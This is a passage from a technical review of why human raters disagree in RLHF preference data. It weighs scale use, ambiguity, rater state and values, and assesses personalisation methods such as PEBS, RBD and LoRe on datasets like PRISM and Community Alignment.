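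A second application used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged whether a chatbot's replies in 350 deliberately provocative conversations were safe. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues analysed five of these raters on 100 of the conversations. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 units of log-odds, so the odds of moving up a category were about 12 times higher for the least severe rater than for the most severe. Severity here means a tendency to give lower scores, and a high score meant that the rater saw harm, so the "most severe" rater flagged the least.

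Each rater's answers differed from the model's predictions by about as much as would be expected under the model. Niu and colleagues infer that the raters were internally consistent and disagreed because they interpreted safety differently. But the model includes some randomness, so a good fit doesn't mean that a rater would give the same answer if asked again. A difference in severity also doesn't show why one person flags more harm than another.

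A severity correction can remove real differences in values, since a person who cares deeply about protecting vulnerable people may flag more conversations on principle. The Rasch model also gives each response a single quality score, so it fits poorly when two raters consistently rank responses in opposite orders. It is therefore more useful for ruling out scale use as the cause of a disagreement than for finding differences in values. If raters still have opposite preferences after the analyst allows for severity and thresholds, scale use can't explain the disagreement.

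### Different readings of the question

Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers, apart from noise:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{view}, \text{rater}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{view}).$$

When this fails, two raters can disagree without wanting different things. Suppose Ella and Farid both give equal weight to information and comfort in an answer. One response scores 80 for information and 30 for comfort, and another scores 40 and 75. Both would narrowly prefer to receive the second, which averages 57.5 against 55. But their task is to pick the more "helpful" response. Ella takes that to mean informative and picks the first, while Farid takes it to mean comforting and picks the second.

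A retest can't detect the problem, because Ella and Farid will each read the word next week the same way they read it before. Collecting more repeats would only make their disagreement look more certain.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each judge the comment "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times and the other never does, because they have different thresholds for offensiveness. The paper models such differences as part of each person's own version of the truth, separately from careless answers.

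DICES may show the same problem. One pair of raters gave answers that correlated at 0.79 on whether a reply expressed a political affiliation, but at −0.17 on whether it broke policy guidelines. Across all five raters, the intraclass correlation was 0.62 for the first question and 0.03 for the second. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that raters interpreted the policy question differently.

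Asking raters to explain their answers can help show whether their stable differences are differences in values. Chew and colleagues studied a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged whether each answer and explanation made sense, without seeing who had written it. On the latent scale, with the residual variance fixed at the usual 3.29, differences in how strict the judges were account for about 21% of the variance, differences between items for 17%, and particular pairings of writer and judge for only 4%.

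The paper treats that last component as a sign that some people share an interpretation. However, in four of the 16 pairings people judged their own earlier answers, so some of the 4% may come from people agreeing with themselves. Chew and colleagues also warn that lasting patterns of agreement don't prove that several answers are right. Two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and experts may disagree with novices because they know more.

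A more direct test is to randomly give some raters a definition of "helpful", or to ask about information and comfort separately. Disagreement that disappears when raters share a definition came from the question's wording. This works only if the definition doesn't tell raters which standard to apply. OpenAI's instructions for judging a summary's accuracy, for example, capped the score at 5 if the summary contained anything absent from the article. Such a rule increases agreement even among raters who would have chosen different standards.

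### Vague requests and matters of style

Sometimes the user's request is unclear even when the researcher's question is clear. *Diverging Preferences* gives the example of a user who writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a reliable database, and the other displays a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations, so two raters with identical tastes could choose differently.

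The researchers selected pairs on which raters favoured opposite responses, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples and recorded the likely causes:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
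| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

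The last row covers factual mistakes and garbled text in the responses, which some raters may have missed or cared less about. No category covers a rater who clicked carelessly. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find a plausible reason for a disagreement even if one rater chose at random.

The table suggests that many contested choices concern style. Raters who consistently differ in their taste for short answers differ in values in the broad sense of what they want, but not in the moral sense often meant by "human values". When a request is unclear, a researcher could rewrite it so that only one interpretation is reasonable, and see whether raters still disagree.

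### Lasting changes in a rater's state

Working conditions may also shift a rater's judgments for weeks or months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They call such a lasting change a rater state shift, and a rater state confound if it affects the recorded preferences.

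Their calculation shows why more data might not remove the effect. If a fraction f of judgments come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises their probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, however many judgments the developer collects. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these choices exactly gives the response a reward advantage of 0.12. Training a language model to maximize that reward could enlarge the effect.

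Shared conditions also make the data less informative. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have an intraclass correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, and no one has measured that correlation among preference raters.

The calculation shows that averaging would not remove a systematic shift if one existed. Psychological strain is documented among workers who moderate content and label harmful material. It remains a hypothesis that people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions and that strain changes their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot that would test measures of emotional style on three versions of a public language model, but they acknowledge that it couldn't trace any differences to the raters.

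A change in raters' state could easily be mistaken for a difference in values. If one contractor's staff are under strain and another's are not, the two groups will disagree consistently, and a retest under the same conditions will reproduce the disagreement. If every rater is affected equally, the average will move but disagreement won't increase, so the change won't show up in the variance components. A better test would be to follow the same raters as their workload and exposure to distressing material change, or to retest them after a break. That requires work records that public datasets rarely include.

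### Does group membership explain the differences?

If slopes reflect values, one might expect them to vary with politics, age or region. Raj compared participants' slopes and offsets with six characteristics: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for the number of tests, none of the six was significantly related to the slope. Only gender was significantly related to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the offset's variance.

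The weak group effects are probably not due to a lack of data. With 1,394 participants and twelve tests, the analysis would usually detect a difference between two groups that explained about 1% of the variance. But people within a demographic group hold many different values, so weak group effects are as compatible with strong value differences between individuals as with differences in scale use. We can therefore conclude that demographic labels are a poor substitute for data on each person, but not whether the slopes reflect values or scale use.

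Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. In the hate-speech ratings that Maurer and colleagues analysed, neither age nor ideology had an overall effect, but older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among conservatives and higher scores among liberals. Such patterns may not generalise. When the researchers split the raters of another dataset into two similar groups that had judged the same texts, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

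*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses group membership to decide which disagreements to keep. Its model assumes that each group has one true label for each item. On any item, a rater either gives the group's label or "spams", which here means answering for any other reason. The model jointly estimates the groups' labels and each rater's competence, which is the probability that the rater does not spam.

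In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, NUTMEG recovered both groups' labels, although it was less accurate for the minority. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model that assumes one true label for everyone. Smaller minorities needed far more labels per item. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30% of raters, but even fifteen gave lower accuracy when the minority was 10%.

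The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions, so real data are a harder test. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how different demographic groups would label texts in the POPQUORN dataset. Cleaning the labels with NUTMEG improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. That fits with Maurer and colleagues, who found no overall demographic effects on its offensiveness ratings.

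NUTMEG's main weakness is that it assumes one label per group. It rates someone who consistently disagrees with their own group for principled reasons as incompetent. If demographic groups explain as little elsewhere as they do in PRISM, NUTMEG would classify most stable individual differences as noise. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by their behaviour instead, but did not test this.

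### Preserving disagreement for its own sake

Xu and colleagues argue that dataset builders should preserve legitimate variation in people's labels because it embodies human pluralism. They call this variation a *Selbstzweck*, Kant's term for an end in itself, so it should be kept even if it doesn't improve a model's accuracy. Merging several people's judgments into one label creates a false appearance of agreement, which matters now that language models influence so many people.

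This position still requires a way to recognise error. Xu and colleagues exclude labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. In one of their examples, 100 people judged a pair of sentences about waves of technological progress. 82 thought that the second sentence followed from the first, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The 17 probably had a valid reason, since "electronics" and "technology" aren't quite the same thing. The person who saw a contradiction may also have had a valid reason or may have made a mistake, and we can't tell which from the count.

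Their argument is strongest as a rule for storing data. A developer who publishes every rater's answers can remove errors later, but the individual answers can't be recovered from a majority verdict. The argument also applies to disagreements that don't come from values, because Xu and colleagues count real ambiguity in the task as legitimate. Training a model on every difference is harder to defend. Ella and Farid's labels are worth keeping, but a model that learned to give Ella dry facts would serve her badly.

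*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* takes a middle position, recommending that we judge how much each task requires raters to draw on their personal beliefs and treat disagreement as signal when the task does require this. This is a sensible starting point, but a single task can produce both disagreement from beliefs and disagreement from mistakes. For example, choosing the more helpful answer draws on personal beliefs, but raters can also misread the question.

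### Evidence that would justify the word "values"

The most convincing evidence would link a rater's slopes to principles the rater has stated. Researchers could ask people, in a different session, whether an assistant should mention risks that the user didn't ask about. If slopes on caution reflect values, people who say yes should have steeper slopes on caution, and their answers should not predict their slopes on unrelated features such as formatting. The survey should make people choose between principles instead of rating each one, because someone who gives extreme scores to chatbot answers may also give extreme scores to principles.

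Noise in both the slopes and the survey would make the link between them look weaker than it is. If stated caution and true slopes correlated at 0.6, and the survey had a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation for average PRISM participants would be only 0.45.

Maurer and colleagues come close to running this test on ratings of harmful language. The raters in a toxicity dataset also completed a questionnaire about their moral intuitions. Those who placed more importance on care (protecting vulnerable people from harm) gave different toxicity ratings, and this effect appeared in both halves of the raters. No demographic characteristic had an overall effect in both halves. But the finding concerns a rater's general level of scoring, not a slope, and some of it could reflect a habit of choosing similar points on the questionnaire and toxicity scales.

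For preferences between chatbot answers, the closest evidence comes from PRISM, where participants' written requests for shorter answers were linked to the weight they gave to length. Raj's slopes are harder to interpret because they measure how strongly a person responds to a reward model's overall score, and it isn't obvious which stated principle should predict that. Raj leaves the cultural and political content of these differences to future work.

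A mismatch between a rater's slopes and stated principles would be harder to interpret than a match. A rater may sincerely say that an assistant should challenge its users, but still give higher scores to answers that agree with their own views. Both measures could be reliable, with the slope reflecting what the rater enjoys and the survey reflecting what they endorse. Researchers could show the rater both results and ask which one a model should follow.

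## Does reliable disagreement mean a model can learn individual preferences?

A personalised model can predict people's choices better than a single shared model if raters favour different responses and a rater's past choices help to predict new ones. A large between-rater variance does not guarantee this improvement, even when the variance is real and reflects values.

### How much can a model gain from knowing the rater?

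As before, $p_h$ is the probability that rater h chooses A from a pair of responses, A and B, and p is the average of $p_h$ across raters. A shared model makes the same prediction for everyone, so it does best by predicting the more popular response, and its accuracy can't exceed max(p, 1 − p). A model that knows who is choosing can predict each rater's favourite, which raises the limit to the mean of max($p_h$, 1 − $p_h$) across raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives both limits from a game in which a player picks a response either before or after learning which user will judge it.

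If A is the more popular response, the difference between the two limits is

$$\text{possible gain} = \operatorname{mean}\big[\max(0,\; 1-2p_h)\big].$$

Only raters who usually choose B contribute to this average, so even large, stable differences among raters who usually choose A don't affect it.

| Probability of choosing A | Between-rater variance | Share of total variance | Limit for a shared model | Limit for an individual model |
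|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for half the raters, 0.2 for the rest | 0.09 | 36% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.6 for the rest | 0.0225 | 12% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.65 for half, 0.35 for the rest | 0.0225 | 9% | 50% | 65% |

The last two populations have the same between-rater variance, but knowing who the rater is adds 15 points of accuracy in one and nothing in the other. Raters who choose A with probability 0.9 and raters who choose it with probability 0.6 both usually choose A, so even a model given the exact probabilities would predict A for everyone.

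Other measures, such as log loss, do improve when a model distinguishes 0.9 from 0.6. Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. For these raters, the best possible log loss is 0.562 for a shared model and 0.499 for an individual one, which is 11% lower with no change in accuracy.

A model can predict a rater's answers more accurately than the rater repeats them. Raters in the 80% camps repeat their answers only 68% of the time, because either the first or the second answer can be a slip. A model that always predicts the rater's usual answer is right 80% of the time.

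The individual limit also assumes that $p_h$ is known for the pair in question, but in practice a model has to infer it from the rater's choices on other pairs. Suppose each rater tosses a coin on first seeing a pair and repeats that choice whenever the pair comes up again. Retest agreement and the individual limit would both be 100%, but a rater's choices on other pairs would not help predict the choice on a new one, so no model could beat 50% there. A model can learn stable disagreement only if the disagreement depends on features that recur across items.

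### Slopes that leave every choice unchanged

Raj proves that if a rater's line in PEBS slopes upward, it can't change which response in a pair scores higher, or which comes first in a longer list. Accuracy on pairs was therefore the same with the shared line and with personal ones (68.34%), even though one PRISM participant had a slightly negative slope (−0.33).

The personal lines did reduce log loss on held-out pairs, by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of raters account for the gain. Raj describes them as raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling, because offsets cancel in comparisons and the reported correlation between offsets and slopes is only 0.09. The slopes are a more likely source of the gain, because a personal slope makes predictions more confident for raters who follow the reward model closely and less confident for those who don't, much like distinguishing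 the raters at 0.9 from those at 0.6.

Raj argues that this still matters for training, because the training algorithms use the size of reward differences as well as their order. In a reinforcement learning test on PRISM, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a certain distance from its starting behaviour, while the corrected reward did not. This result supports calibrating rewards, but it doesn't show that the resulting model serves people with different favourites.

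Raj reports much larger gains from a further experiment, which used the corrected rewards to relabel the preference pairs and then trained new language models on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Pair accuracy on participants outside the training data rose by 8.81 points for one base model in a single run, and by an average of 12.90 points over seven runs for another. The proof doesn't rule out these gains, because both the labels and the trained model change.

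It is unclear what these gains measure, because the paper doesn't say whether the held-out pairs carried the participants' own choices or relabelled ones. If they were relabelled, the new models may only have learned to agree with the reward model that did the relabelling. Personal slopes can't explain much of the gain, because a positive slope doesn't change which of two responses gets the higher reward, so the corrected and uncorrected rewards would produce the same labels. The test participants were also new, so the models had no personal data about them. Relabelling with the uncorrected reward would show whether PEBS contributed anything.

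### Separating shared and individual weights

A more direct test is to let raters weigh the features of a response differently and see whether this helps to predict new choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, do this with a method they call RBD. They start from an existing reward model, which they freeze and use to convert each prompt x and response y into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). The reward for rater u is then

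$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Each column of V is a direction that combines the 4,096 numbers into one score. The weights $\bar w$ show how much raters in general value each direction, and $\delta_u$ shows how rater u's weights differ from those. Both can be negative, so one rater can reward what another penalises.

RBD learns V, $\bar w$ and every $\delta_u$ together by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood. A penalty on large individual departures has much the same effect as shrinkage in PEBS. After fitting the model, the researchers set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measure how much accuracy on held-out choices changes.

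The Community Alignment test used 200 raters with a median of 225 pairs each and held out 20% of the conversation turns. The original reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices correctly, and RBD predicted about 67%. The shared weights accounted for the whole improvement. The individual weights contributed −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across repeated fits. That standard deviation doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 200 raters.

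The penalty might have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues varied its strength and also removed it. Without it, the individual contribution was −0.12 points, again within the noise. They found no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250.

They fitted versions with between one and 20 directions. The version with one direction could hardly have improved predictions, because it makes each rater's reward a multiple of the same score, as in PEBS, and this changes the predicted choices only if the multiple is negative. The multiple was negative in 13 of 1,000 individual fits. With more directions, raters could differ in which features they favoured, but predictions still didn't improve.

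New raters might offer a better chance, because the shared weights come from other people and can't already have absorbed their tastes. The researchers learned V and $\bar w$ from 140 raters, then estimated $\delta_u$ for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from each new rater | Accuracy with shared weights | Accuracy after adapting | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
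| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to individual raters never helped, and with five or ten pairs it probably fitted noise. The shared weights worked about as well for new raters as for raters in the training data, and they beat the original reward model by 2.9 points.

Across 1,029 PRISM participants, weights fitted to one person also predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to another participant chosen at random. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per person as Community Alignment, so its null result is weaker evidence.

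### A formatting error that looked like success

RBD builds on a method from *LoRe* (2025), by Bose, Xiong and colleagues, which also gives each rater a set of weights on shared directions. Those weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so with only one direction, every rater has the same reward. Representing two opposed tastes takes two directions that point opposite ways.

Eldagla and colleagues obtained much lower accuracies than *LoRe* had reported, and traced the difference to an error in the published code. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected response as a list, so the rejected one reached the model surrounded by brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. The error was in both the training and test data, so testing on held-out data didn't expose it. When they formatted both responses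 in the same way, test accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the original reward model's. *LoRe*'s developers confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

The code had a second mistake: it was supposed to keep the learned directions close to the one the original reward model uses for scoring, but it loaded an unrelated set of internal weights. With both mistakes corrected, the method largely memorised the Community Alignment training pairs. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the test choices, about 3 points below the original reward model.

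### Could RBD have found individual preferences?

Eldagla and colleagues checked this by planting preferences in the data. In one control, they created 60 artificial raters who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities, and had them all judge the same responses. A single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%. On average, a rater's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another rater's direction did, compared with a difference of about zero in the real datasets.

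In the other control, the researchers picked a direction in real PRISM responses, removed any existing preference along it, and added an artificial one so that two groups of raters favored opposite ends of it. Accuracy was 54% with no planted preference and 83% with one half as large as the typical difference between two responses. The method needed only 15 pairs per rater to do this, so the small amount of data in PRISM doesn't by itself prevent it from working.

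But both controls are easier than the real task. The artificial raters never contradict themselves, and the researchers left out pairs on which those raters were nearly indifferent. In the PRISM control, RBD almost completely recovered even the weakest preference they planted, so the results don't show how weak a preference must be for RBD to miss it. Both controls also define the preferences using the same 4,096 numbers that RBD works from, so they can't show whether those numbers capture the qualities on which real people differ.

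The paper accepts most of this. It limits its conclusion to what RBD can recover from two datasets with one underlying reward model, and says that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. Even with the artificial raters, the method matched only about half of them to their own direction.

### One preference that does carry over

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a personal preference in Community Alignment that does improve predictions. They summarised how two responses differ using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data with a few active features. It learned 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature. For each one, they fitted a mixed-effects logistic model that controlled for length and had slopes that varied by rater.

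Raters differed most over whether an answer used paragraphs or lists. The average slope for paragraphs was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. When they split the raters in half and estimated each feature's standard deviation separately in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.77. This shows that some features reliably divide raters more than others, but it doesn't show that any one rater's slope is reliable.

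To test individual slopes, Movva and colleagues fitted a shared model to the raters who had given the fewest judgments. For each of the other raters, they adjusted only the model's weight on paragraphs, using one to 16 of that person's conversations, and then predicted the person's choices in the remaining conversations. The personal weight raised AUC by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random pair in which the first response won higher than a random pair in which it lost.

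The two studies used the same dataset but different tests:

| | RBD | Personal weight on paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| What varies by rater | Weights on up to 20 learned directions | One weight on one feature |
| Source of the shared model | The same raters, or a random group of others | Raters with fewer judgments |
| Held-out data | Conversation turns | Whole conversations |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
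| Gain | None | Up to 1.1% |

The way the data were split can't explain why only the second study found a gain. That study held out whole conversations, which is the stricter test because turns from one conversation may share a topic and a mood, so RBD had, if anything, the easier task.

The number of weights is a more plausible reason. Sixteen conversations are a reasonable amount of data for estimating one weight, but eight weights leave much less data for each, and noise in the unimportant weights can cancel the benefit of the important one. Movva and colleagues say that Community Alignment has too little data per rater to estimate many weights at once. They also chose the feature because it divided raters most, while RBD had to learn useful directions.

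A personal weight can also improve AUC without changing accuracy. Suppose a model gives response A a 60% chance of winning in one pair and a 70% chance in another, and A wins only the first. If the weight swaps the two probabilities, AUC improves, but the model still predicts A both times. Some of the reported gain could come from such changes.

The choice of shared model may also have contributed. Raters who give many judgments may differ as a group from those who give few. If more of the frequent raters like paragraphs, for example, each personal weight would partly correct for that group difference. RBD's test on new raters avoids this by assigning raters to the two groups at random.

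Even perfect knowledge of this preference would add little accuracy. If two responses differed only on paragraphs, by one standard deviation, the published mean and standard deviation imply that a shared model could predict at most about 59% of choices and an individual model about 61%. For the next most divisive feature with a clear average preference, practical suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical reframing, the gain is about 0.2 percentage points because few raters have the minority preference. The gain would be larger in pairs where other features cancel the average preference, and zero in pairs where both responses use the same format. An overall gain of a few tenths of a point is therefore plausible, and RBD could easily have missed it.

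In this case, a taste in formatting carried over. Movva and colleagues regard that as an advantage, since a developer can personalise layout without reinforcing anyone's political views. But this result is weak evidence that models can learn people's deeper values from such data.

### Examples from the same rater

A language model might learn individual preferences from a few examples, without estimating weights. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to compare chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. They showed a language model one to eight of an annotator's past judgments and asked it to predict new ones. Some versions also included the annotator's spoken reasons, recorded afterwards, or a log of their clicks and reading order.

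Averaged over all versions, accuracy was 48.0% for harmlessness and 51.0% for helpfulness, compared with 45.2% and 49.6% for the language model without examples. Because any examples may clarify the task, a better comparison is with examples from another annotator. Accuracy was higher with the annotator's own examples than with another annotator's, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. Both differences were statistically significant, which is evidence that the examples contained information about the individual annotator.

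A much simpler method, always predicting an annotator's most frequent answer, did about as well. It was 1.9 points more accurate for harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate for helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. How often a person chooses "neutral" matters a lot here, and among the ten annotators who did both tasks, this tendency correlated at 0.73 between the tasks. Like an offset in ratings, it is stable and predictable but gives little information about which response the person prefers.

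He and colleagues also examined the 20% to 23% of items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The model gave the annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time. They point out that a prediction based on consensus would score zero, but guessing at random among three options would score 33%, so the model learned very little about what made these judgments unusual.

Spoken reasons improved predictions the most. Given eight examples with reasons, the best model reached 58.1% accuracy for harmlessness, 9.9 points higher than without examples. Click logs generally made predictions worse. No annotator judged the same item twice, so we can't tell whether 58.1% is close to the limit set by the annotators' own inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that their study lacked a delayed retest.

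### Learning features that suit new raters

Most users of a chatbot will not have contributed to its training data. Barreto and colleagues propose learning a set of reward features from many raters, then estimating only a new person's weights on them. The reward is a weighted sum of features, similar to RBD's. The main difference is that they train the whole language model to produce the features, using data that identify the rater, whereas RBD uses the output of a frozen model.

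They also derive a limit on how far a model's loss on its training data can differ from its loss across the whole population. For a given model and a large number of raters, m, who each make n judgments, the limit is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{\text{within-rater variance}}{n} + \text{between-rater variance}\right)},$$

where g depends only on how certain the guarantee has to be. The variances here are of the model's loss, not of the choices themselves. More judgments per rater shrink the first term but leave the second untouched, so only more raters can reduce it. If the within-rater variance is 0.09 and the between-rater variance 0.01, 1,000 raters with ten judgments each give a limit about 2.4 times smaller than 100 raters with 100 judgments each. This applies to learning what people in general are like, not to estimating one person's weights.

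The main experiments used artificial raters. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and the model's learned features had to approximate these properties. Given ten examples from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with ten examples in the prompt.

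Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model without rater identities, then adjusted its final layer for each new person. The adjusted model did no better than the original. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how raters differ. RBD relies on a frozen reward model, so it may have the same weakness, although it learns its own directions from identified raters. Another possible reason the adjustment failed is that the final layer has far too many weights to fit from ten examples.

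The researchers used eight or ten existing reward models in place of human raters and held out one at a time. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But reward models always give the same judgment on the same comparison, and the test included only examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The researchers conjecture that the advantage would be larger with the real people whose preferences those models average. The RBD results on PRISM and Community Alignment don't support this so far.

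### When PRISM participants returned

*PRISM-X* tested personalisation with 530 participants from the original PRISM study, two years later. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned a separate representation of each participant from their old ratings, and another had learned from everyone's ratings pooled together. Both beat a generic model and a model given a written description of the participant. The individual model did marginally better than the pooled one.

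Some tastes may have changed in two years, which would hide preferences that were real at the time. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly. The researchers note that people with different preferences tend to write different prompts, so a model trained on everyone's data can learn which kind of answer suits each kind of prompt. A small advantage for the individual model shows only that knowing who the participant is adds little information beyond the prompt.

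Zhang et al. had more success with their personalised reward model, P-GenRM, which improved on the best earlier model by an average of 2.77% across PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on chatbot answers. But the rival models differ from P-GenRM in many ways besides how they use personal data. Giving P-GenRM another person's history, as He et al. did with their examples, would show how much of its accuracy depends on having the right person's history.

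### Why PEBS and the RBD result are compatible

PEBS finds large, stable differences between PRISM participants, while RBD finds nothing useful about individuals in the same dataset. Both can be correct because they concern different ways in which raters differ. PEBS learns the level and steepness of each person's scores, while RBD's accuracy can improve only if raters differ in direction, meaning they weigh features in different proportions, as Ana and Chloe did in the earlier example.

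However, the positive slopes in PEBS don't prove that participants' preferences share a direction. Suppose the shared reward is 3 × relevance + 1 × detail, and one rater's true preference is 3 × relevance − 1 × detail. If the two features are independent and equally variable, this rater's slope on the shared reward is 0.8, which looks like ordinary agreement. But if the features are also normally distributed, the rater would prefer the response with the lower shared reward in about 20% of pairs. PEBS can't represent this difference because it uses only the combined score.

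PRISM provides some evidence of such differences. If the length slopes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated are normally distributed, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. Identifying every one of them would barely raise a model's overall accuracy, but the shared model would be consistently wrong about length for those people.

### Noisy preferences can still be learned

Conversely, a model may be able to learn individual preferences even when raters are inconsistent. Suppose half the raters choose the more detailed response 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. Their retest agreement is 52%, barely above chance, and between-rater variance is only 4% of the total. But a model given each rater's group would predict 60% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a shared model.

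The simplest way to identify someone's camp is to count which kind of response they have chosen more often:

| Past choices by the rater | Chance of identifying the camp | Accuracy on the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 68% | 53.7% |
| 25 | 85% | 56.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 59.6% |

This assumes that every past choice was between a more and a less detailed response, that nothing else about the responses mattered, and that the errors were independent. Real pairs differ in many ways at once, so learning as much about any one preference would usually take more choices. With enough data, a model's accuracy could still rise by almost 10 points in this example. For the raters who choose A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, between-rater variance is 12% of the total, three times the share in this example, but no amount of data would improve accuracy.

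## What data would allow a sound split?

PRISM has many ratings per person but few shared items, and PluriHarms has shared items but no repeat ratings. To separate disagreement between raters from noise within raters, a study needs both shared items and repeat ratings of the same item by the same person. A small pilot can show how large the study has to be.

### Designing the study

Each rater needs a code that stays the same across items and sessions. The code can be random, so it doesn't have to identify the person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public benchmarks often omit such codes. Without them, an analyst can't tell whether two judgments came from the same person.

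All raters should judge a common block of items, so that a rater's high average can't come from having seen better responses. The block should include a random sample of ordinary responses, because using only contested ones would exaggerate disagreement. Raters can also judge other items, which researchers should assign at random so that raters' interests don't determine what they see.

The repeated items should come from the common block, so that the analyst can compare retest agreement with between-rater agreement on the same items. They should appear days later, not marked as repeats, and with the positions of the two responses swapped, so that a habit of picking one side doesn't look like a stable preference. Researchers should also try to get every rater back for the second session, since retesting only the most diligent raters would understate the noise.

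The features of interest should vary widely across responses and independently of each other. For example, researchers could prepare each answer in four versions: short and cautious, short and blunt, long and cautious, and long and blunt. Length and caution would then be uncorrelated, so controlling for length would leave all the variation in caution available for estimating slopes.

Finally, the data should include the order of the items, the order of the responses within each pair, and how long each judgment took. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) recorded all three in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, where 94 people rated pairs of PRISM responses as text or as synthetic speech. Raters saw or heard the responses one after the other and tended to favour the second. They worked faster as the session went on, but their scores didn't drift.

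That study also shows why a dataset should record which response a rater chose and not just its position. Agreement was close to zero when the researchers calculated it from the labels "A" and "B". These labels depended on presentation order, so two raters who preferred the same response could have given it opposite labels.

### Predicting the reliability of other designs

A decision study takes variance components from one dataset and predicts how reliable the results of a different design would be. In the worked example from the section on random effects, the variance was 200 for items, 150 for the rater-by-item interaction and 550 for the residual. If n raters each score every item k times, the reliability of the items' average scores is

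$$\frac{200}{200 + \dfrac{150}{n} + \dfrac{550}{nk}}.$$

With ten scores per item, reliability is 0.74 if ten raters each score the item once and 0.70 if five raters each score it twice. Using more raters gives higher reliability here because it averages out differences in taste as well as noise.

The priorities change if the aim is to learn how one person ranks the items, because that person's taste is then part of what the analyst wants to measure. The reliability is 350/(350 + 550/k), where k is the number of times the person scores each item. Only repeat scores from that person can improve it, and it rises from 0.39 with one score per item to 0.56 with two and 0.79 with six.

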